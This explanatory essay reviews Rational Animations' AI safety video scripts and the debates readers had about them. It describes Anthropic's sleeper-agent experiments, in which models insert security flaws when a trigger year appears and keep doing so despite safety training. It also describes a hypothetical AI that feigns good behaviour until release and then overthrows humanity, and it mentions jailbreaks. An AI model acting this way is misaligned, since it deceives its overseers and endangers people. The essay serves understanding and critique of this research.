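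Adding the word "intended" would have fixed the script's definition. Viewers will probably still understand the idea, because the script then uses the term correctly when it describes the ways the CoinRun agent could have turned out. The claim that this happens "all the time" is more misleading, because nothing later in the script corrects it. Nobody had commented on the LessWrong post by July 2025, and the only comments on the EA Forum copy are a compliment and an automatic summary. A lack of comments is therefore poor evidence that a script has no mistakes.

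The script ends with a more speculative case, in which scientists find a reward that captures what humans truly want and use it to train an AI smarter than any human. They might get an AI that does what they want, or one that works out that it will be penalized for misbehaving, behaves well until they release it and then overthrows humanity. Both would look the same in training. Shah and colleagues describe the same pair of systems and stress that goal misgeneralization does not predict which one training will produce. The script fairly presents both as possibilities and gives no odds.

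### The apology

Writer titled the LessWrong post "Our new video about goal misgeneralization, plus an apology". The apology was for the studio's output in 2024, not for an error. Writer had wanted more technical videos about AI safety that year, but the studio had made only four videos on AI safety and eight in all. Two of the four were mainly stories, and two covered older papers. Writer blamed this largely on slow production and announced changes that would let the studio make more videos on the same budget and keep up with newer research.

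Output rose in 2025, when Writer posted seven scripts between January and August, six of them on AI. One was about how people can supervise AIs whose work is too hard for them to check, and another was about a model of how soon AI will automate all mental work. The studio was less successful at keeping up with new research, since the August script covered work from early 2024.

### Alternatives to inner and outer alignment

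The January script also relates to a plan that Writer had mentioned about a year earlier. Many people who work on alignment divide it into outer alignment, which means giving an AI a training goal that captures what its designers want, and inner alignment, which means getting the AI to adopt that goal. A LessWrong post criticizing this division persuaded Writer that the studio should still explain it but "definitely also cover alternative frames".

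Writer especially liked the post's idea of "loss as chisel". The loss is the score that training tries to reduce. In this view, it is a tool that shapes the AI, and it doesn't have to describe the goal the AI should end up with, just as a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. Writer concluded that a successfully aligned AI might be neither outer aligned nor inner aligned. Writer also wanted to learn more about shard theory, an account of how minds form.

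The January script does not carry out this plan. It begins with a reminder of the studio's videos on outer alignment and ends by classifying its last scenario as "inner misalignment". That scenario also depends on separating inner from outer alignment, because the reward is assumed to be perfect and the remaining question is whether the AI will adopt the goal behind it. The passage on evolution comes closest to the chisel idea, since selection for offspring produced many separate drives and no single wish to have as many children as possible. The distinction between robust skills and robust goals is another way to sort failures, but the script does not present it as a replacement for inner and outer alignment. The script includes a promise of more videos on how these concepts relate, so Writer may have meant to cover the alternatives later.

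### Sleeper agents

The August 2025 script, *AI Sleeper Agents* (Burden, 2025), gives a fuller explanation of the limits of the research it describes. It covers experiments in which the AI company Anthropic trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code but inserted security flaws when its prompt gave a certain year. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour.

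Anthropic did find a way to detect the hidden behaviour. Researchers showed a model two invented conversations, one in which it told the truth and one in which it lied, and recorded the numbers passing through its network in each. They used the difference between the two sets of numbers as a scale, and could tell from a new prompt's position on it whether the prompt would set off the behaviour.

Burden first calls this "a reliable way to detect sleeper agents", but then explains that Anthropic deliberately made these models deceptive, so the work does not show that deceptive models arise naturally. The test may also work so well only because of how Anthropic trained the models, and could fail on a model that became deceptive another way. The CoinRun passage needed a similar warning, because those researchers had also set out to produce the failure they found.

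## The dispute over the 2025 video made with ControlAI

Most of the studio's LessWrong posts drew no comments, but the script it made with ControlAI drew 17, and readers found two errors that Writer later conceded. ControlAI campaigns for governments to act on the risk of human extinction from AI. Rational Animations released *What happens if AI just keeps getting smarter?* on YouTube on 2 May 2025. Arthur Frost, one of the two writers of the 2023 screenplay, wrote the script with Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and chief executive. They adapted the main points of *The Compendium*, an online text about extinction risk from AI, and ControlAI gave extensive feedback over several rounds.

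### The script's argument

Frost and Miotti ask viewers to imagine a line that shows AI capabilities over time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to the models of 2025, and then extend it in steps:

1. AI systems keep improving until they reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this video means the ability to do anything a human can do on a computer.
2. An AGI can do AI research, so each generation of AIs builds a better one. AI already helps a little by designing chips, creating training data and writing code for experiments.
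3. The result is a superintelligence, more capable than all of humanity put together. AIs work much faster than people, a company can run millions of copies, and an improvement to one copy can spread to all the others.
4. The process stops only at the limits set by physics, where AI would have abilities that look like magic to us.
5. Nobody knows how to make such an AI do what we want. It would probably wipe us out without hating us, as builders destroy an ant hill to make room for a skyscraper.

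In Rational Animations' script, this is the "default path", which people can still avoid by stopping or slowing AI development until they have the institutions and science to control AI. Frost and Miotti give no date and admit the future could go differently. One LessWrong reader called the video fantastic but complained that it runs through the timeline about four times with little transition, which might confuse newcomers.

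The later steps all depend on the first, and Frost and Miotti answer two doubts about it. They answer the claim that AIs don't really understand anything by saying that a chess program beats world champions whether or not it understands chess. They also say that people have predicted for years that progress would hit a wall, and have kept being wrong. The narrator then adds that the way we train AIs draws on "fundamental principles of computation", which suggest that a large enough model could do any intellectual task that humans can. The universal approximation theorem appears on screen as the narrator speaks.

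### The universal approximation theorem

A commenter on LessWrong called it dishonest to show the theorem there. The commenter wrote that many other mathematical tools, including polynomials and sums of sine waves, have the same property. The theorem also has no bearing on how well a trained model handles inputs that weren't in its training data, which the commenter thought mattered far more for general capabilities.

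The theorem is about functions, which turn some numbers into others. A program that recognizes handwritten digits, for example, turns the brightness of each pixel into a score for each digit. In its best-known form the theorem covers continuous functions, whose output never jumps, on a bounded domain that includes its own edges, such as all lists of *d* numbers from 0 to 1. For any such function *g* and any permitted error ε greater than zero, there is a neural network *f* for which

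|*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| ≤ ε for every *x* in the domain.

One layer of artificial neurons between the input and the output is enough, if it can be as wide as necessary.

In the university lecture notes *Universal Approximation*, Sutherland (2025) proves a simple version for functions of one number. The proof cuts the range from 0 to 1 into short pieces and uses one neuron for each, so that the network's output is constant within a piece. If the function never rises or falls by more than 5 units per unit of input, pieces of length 0.02 keep the error within 0.1, so 50 neurons are enough. In effect, the network is a lookup table that finds the piece containing the input and returns a stored value.

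This works badly with many inputs. With ten steps per axis, a table for two inputs needs 10², or 100, cells. A small 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 inputs, so its table needs 10⁷⁸⁴ cells, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Even where a suitable network exists, training may not find it. Sutherland points out that finding the weights that best fit the training data is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Developers instead use gradient descent, which changes the weights step by step to reduce the error, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this will get close to the best fit.

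The theorem also doesn't help with generalization. Suppose one function is right everywhere, and another matches it on every training example but is wrong everywhere else, except in tiny regions where it switches from right to wrong. Both can be continuous, so the theorem guarantees a network for each, but it gives no reason to expect that training will produce the first.

In an example very close to the video's claim, Sutherland says that some network can approximate how a very smart human would respond to any text of up to 128,000 bytes, but it would be extremely large. A gigantic decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple tests, could do the same, but few people would take that as a sign that decision trees will soon match humans.

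### How many neurons it takes

Another commenter went further and wrote that the theorem "requires exponentially many neurons" in the number of inputs, as many as a lookup table would need. If so, the theorem cannot even explain why a reasonably small network can recognize handwritten digits.

The claim is right for the class of functions the theorem covers. Sutherland confirms that any method that has to work for arbitrary continuous functions needs the exponential size, so it isn't just a weakness of the proof. Adding layers doesn't solve the problem by itself. The LessWrong post *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* says that even deep networks need a number of weights that grows exponentially with the number of inputs if they must handle smooth functions in general.

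But that is the worst case. A network that only has to report the average brightness of 784 pixels needs little more than 784 weights. Many useful functions are harder to compute than an average but still have a structure that a deep network can use. *Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) studies functions built from a moderate number of small functions, each with only a few inputs. To approximate such a function of *d* inputs to an accuracy of ε, a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of ε⁻ᵈ weights, but a deep network that copies the function's structure needs only about *d*ε⁻². For 784 inputs and an accuracy of 0.1, ignoring constant factors, these estimates are 10⁷⁸⁴ weights for the network with one hidden layer and 78,400 for the deep network.

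The inputs can have structure too. Nearly all the cells in the lookup table for images represent random static that no camera will ever record. Researchers therefore often assume that real data lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. *Sparse-Aware Neural Networks for Nonlinear Functionals* (2026) lists this assumption among the common ways to avoid the exponential growth.

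The commenter suggested that the success of neural networks is better explained by their ability to do efficiently whatever a computer can do efficiently. Computers combine simple logic gates, and a network can imitate the gates. According to Sutherland, if a computer can work out a yes-or-no function of binary inputs in *T* steps, a network whose size grows no faster than *T*² can do it too. Danhofer and colleagues prove that every function a computer can calculate efficiently has the structure that deep networks exploit.

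If a computer could do human intellectual work in a feasible number of steps, a network of feasible size could do it too. This argument would have supported the narration much better than the theorem on screen. Frost and Miotti don't argue for its premise, but many people who expect AGI accept it.

It still leaves open whether training will find the network, and the narrator's sentence is about "the way we train AIs". Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result that if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as much of cryptography assumes, then no efficient method can learn every small circuit from examples of its inputs and outputs. Many kinds of function can still be learned, and showing a model the intermediate steps often helps. In *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, Huang, Rosasco and Fiorito (2026) limit the size of a network's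 weights rather than their number, and prove bounds on its prediction error that avoid the exponential growth for functions with this structure.

The script's case for AGI would be only slightly weaker without the theorem, because it relies mainly on the record of AI progress. Unlike the theorem, that record is evidence about systems people have trained.

### Writer's concession

Another reader agreed that the argument was invalid but thought the studio might be "genuinely confused", since a surprising number of people in machine learning believe that the theorem explains why deep learning works. The first commenter then withdrew the charge of dishonesty. They had imagined someone deliberately throwing vaguely related mathematics at viewers and trusting them not to understand it, but now thought a misunderstanding was more likely.

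Writer replied much later and began by acknowledging the delay. The comment came after the studio posted its script on sleeper agents at the end of August 2025, so it was written nearly four months after the video at the earliest. It probably dates from before May 2026, because Writer mentioned "May" without giving a year. Writer found the readers' discussion of the theorem "broadly correct" and called the error an honest mistake. The script's main author, presumably Frost, had disagreed when Writer last asked him in May. Writer did not give the main author's reasons.

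Writer said the studio tries "quite hard to make everything true and not misleading" and that its scripts and storyboards "go through multiple rounds of feedback". Writer added that the studio absolutely did not want to be deceptive.

There is no reason to doubt this, but several rounds of feedback will miss a mathematical error if none of the reviewers knows the mathematics. This error was in the picture, so a reviewer who read only the narration could not have caught it. Writer did not say who the reviewers are. The post credits only one outside reviewer, ControlAI, which had an interest in making the case persuasive. Later that year, Liu and Writer credited external reviewers as well as the team for a script about when AI will automate all mental work.

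### "Every top AI company"

The other factual error was in the narration. Frost and Miotti wrote that "the founders of every top AI company have spoken out" about the risk of extinction. A reader knew of no such statement from the Chinese company DeepSeek or its founder, Liang Wenfeng.

Writer accepted this at once, explaining that the studio had written that part before DeepSeek became a "top lab" and had then "failed to notice there was an adjustment to make". This is plausible, since animation takes months and the group of leading companies can change in that time. A claim about every company in that group needs another check just before release. The script's opening avoids the problem by referring to the chief executives of "leading AI companies" who signed a warning in 2023, and the later sentence could have done the same.

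In July 2026, the EA Forum copy of Rational Animations' script for *What if AI just keeps getting smarter* still had the sentence about every top company, with no note beside it. It is unclear whether the studio added a correction to the YouTube description, as it did for the longtermism video in 2021. Writer did not mention one in either reply.

The theorem is harder to correct in the text because the posted narration never names it. Readers on LessWrong can learn about the error from the comments. The only comment on the EA Forum is an automatic summary that omits the theorem, so readers there can't tell that the video showed it.

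### Endorsing one organization

At the end of the video, the narrator thanks ControlAI for the support that made it possible for viewers to watch the video, and asks them to visit ControlAI's website and "join the movement". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the video was great but wished it had not been tied to one organization. He would have preferred a general overview of what people can do about AI risk, which he thought would hold up better over time and be less likely to betray viewers' trust.

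Writer agreed with the first point. A general ending would not depend on one organization's reputation, or on how good a particular action seemed at the time. The studio had already had a similar problem in December 2023, when it had to correct its description of how BlueDot Impact accepts applications. But Writer wanted to know whether Habryka would have objected to any organization or had doubts about ControlAI in particular, and what he meant by betraying trust.

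Habryka said he had reservations about ControlAI but would also avoid such endorsements in general, because robustly trustworthy organizations are rare and hard to identify. LessWrong keeps advertisements and job postings for particular organizations off its front page. He said he was sad to have made one exception, a fundraising post for Lightcone, the organization behind the site.

Habryka's concern about trust was less about a scandal than about what viewers would see next. He expected them to come across other ControlAI material, such as content that stirred up anger about deepfakes. He thought the group wanted to ban deepfakes because a ban would help slow down AI, not because it really believed they were worth banning. In his view, viewers who had believed the campaign would have been used, and cooperation on AI risk would become harder. Habryka offered no evidence in the thread for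 this account of ControlAI's motives, and Writer did not reply to it.

Another reader asked which organizations he did consider robustly trustworthy, especially any that also improve public and policymaker understanding. The reader suggested that it is easier to stay trustworthy if you don't communicate much with outsiders. This is the best argument on the studio's side. If the studio recommended only groups with spotless records, those groups might do little campaigning, and a video that calls for urgent political action would leave viewers with nobody to join.

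Habryka's general policy seems right for this video even if he was wrong about ControlAI. ControlAI's founder helped write the script, and its support made the video possible, so the studio was poorly placed to judge independently whether viewers should join. The narrator acknowledges the support, which lets viewers discount the recommendation, but only after presenting the whole argument. The studio could have thanked ControlAI and still listed several ways to help.

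In 2021, Writer had minimized the channel's links to effective altruism and LessWrong so that a weak video would not damage them. Habryka worried instead that an organization would damage the channel and everyone else who works on AI risk.

### The comparison with extinct species

The longest argument in the thread was about Frost and Miotti's comparison of humanity to the many species that people have driven extinct. They write that humanity would probably go extinct for the same reason. People did not want to wipe those species out, but they had other plans for the world and did not think the animals worth the trouble of saving.

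The reader who had found the timeline confusing also found this irrational. The reader objected that people had destroyed the American buffalo and the passenger pigeon for selfish and short-sighted reasons, not merely neglected them. The reader also said that the most intelligent people today care more about ecosystems than most, and asked why a superintelligence would care less. Finally, the reader argued that a language model learns from human writing and takes on a character from it. A much smarter model would then behave partly as people have imagined such an AI, and stories about ruthless machines could make a ruthless one more likely.

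The point about hunting is true of those two animals but only slightly weakens the comparison. Hunters killed passenger pigeons for food and money, not to exterminate the species. Many other species have died out because people cleared their habitat, which is even closer to what the script describes.

Other readers replied that an AI would not need to be malicious. If it built a Dyson sphere, a structure around the Sun that captures the Sun's energy, everyone on Earth would die as a side effect, so "lack of care for us is more than enough". One reader suggested thinking of microbes rather than animals, since most people give microbes no thought.

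The first reader doubted that an AI trained on human thought would consider billions of deaths an acceptable price for anything, because intelligent beings seem to become more conscientious. Another reader replied by citing the orthogonality thesis, the view that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. An AI that places no value on humanity will sacrifice it for anything the AI values even slightly. Another offered the mathematician John von Neumann, who urged the United States to attack the Soviet Union before it could build up its nuclear weapons, as an example of a brilliant person who could coldly accept mass death. This reader was right to doubt that the example should settle anything, because one man tells us little about AI.

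An AI's indifference is enough to kill us only if the AI has the power to reshape the world, its goals lead it to take things people need to survive, and it cares too little about us to give up what sparing us would require. It might not have to give up much. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that cared about people even a little might leave a gap in its Dyson sphere. An AI in a hurry, or one that needed Earth's own materials, would have to give up more.

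The disagreement is mostly about whether a real AI would place exactly zero value on people. The orthogonality thesis implies only that such an AI is possible, not that training on human writing is likely to produce one. One commenter called lack of care "the default state of any unaligned AI". This is true by definition if "unaligned" means not caring about people at all. If it means only that the AI's goals differ somewhat from those its makers intended, the AI might still care enough to keep us alive, though perhaps not in a world we would choose.

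Both sides also cited jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The first reader took them as a sign that the real danger is a person who tells a powerful AI to do harm, while the opposing reader took them as proof that today's models are not even moderately aligned. Both can be right, because a model that drops its values when someone words a request cleverly is open to misuse, and developers have little reason to trust those values in a far more capable system.
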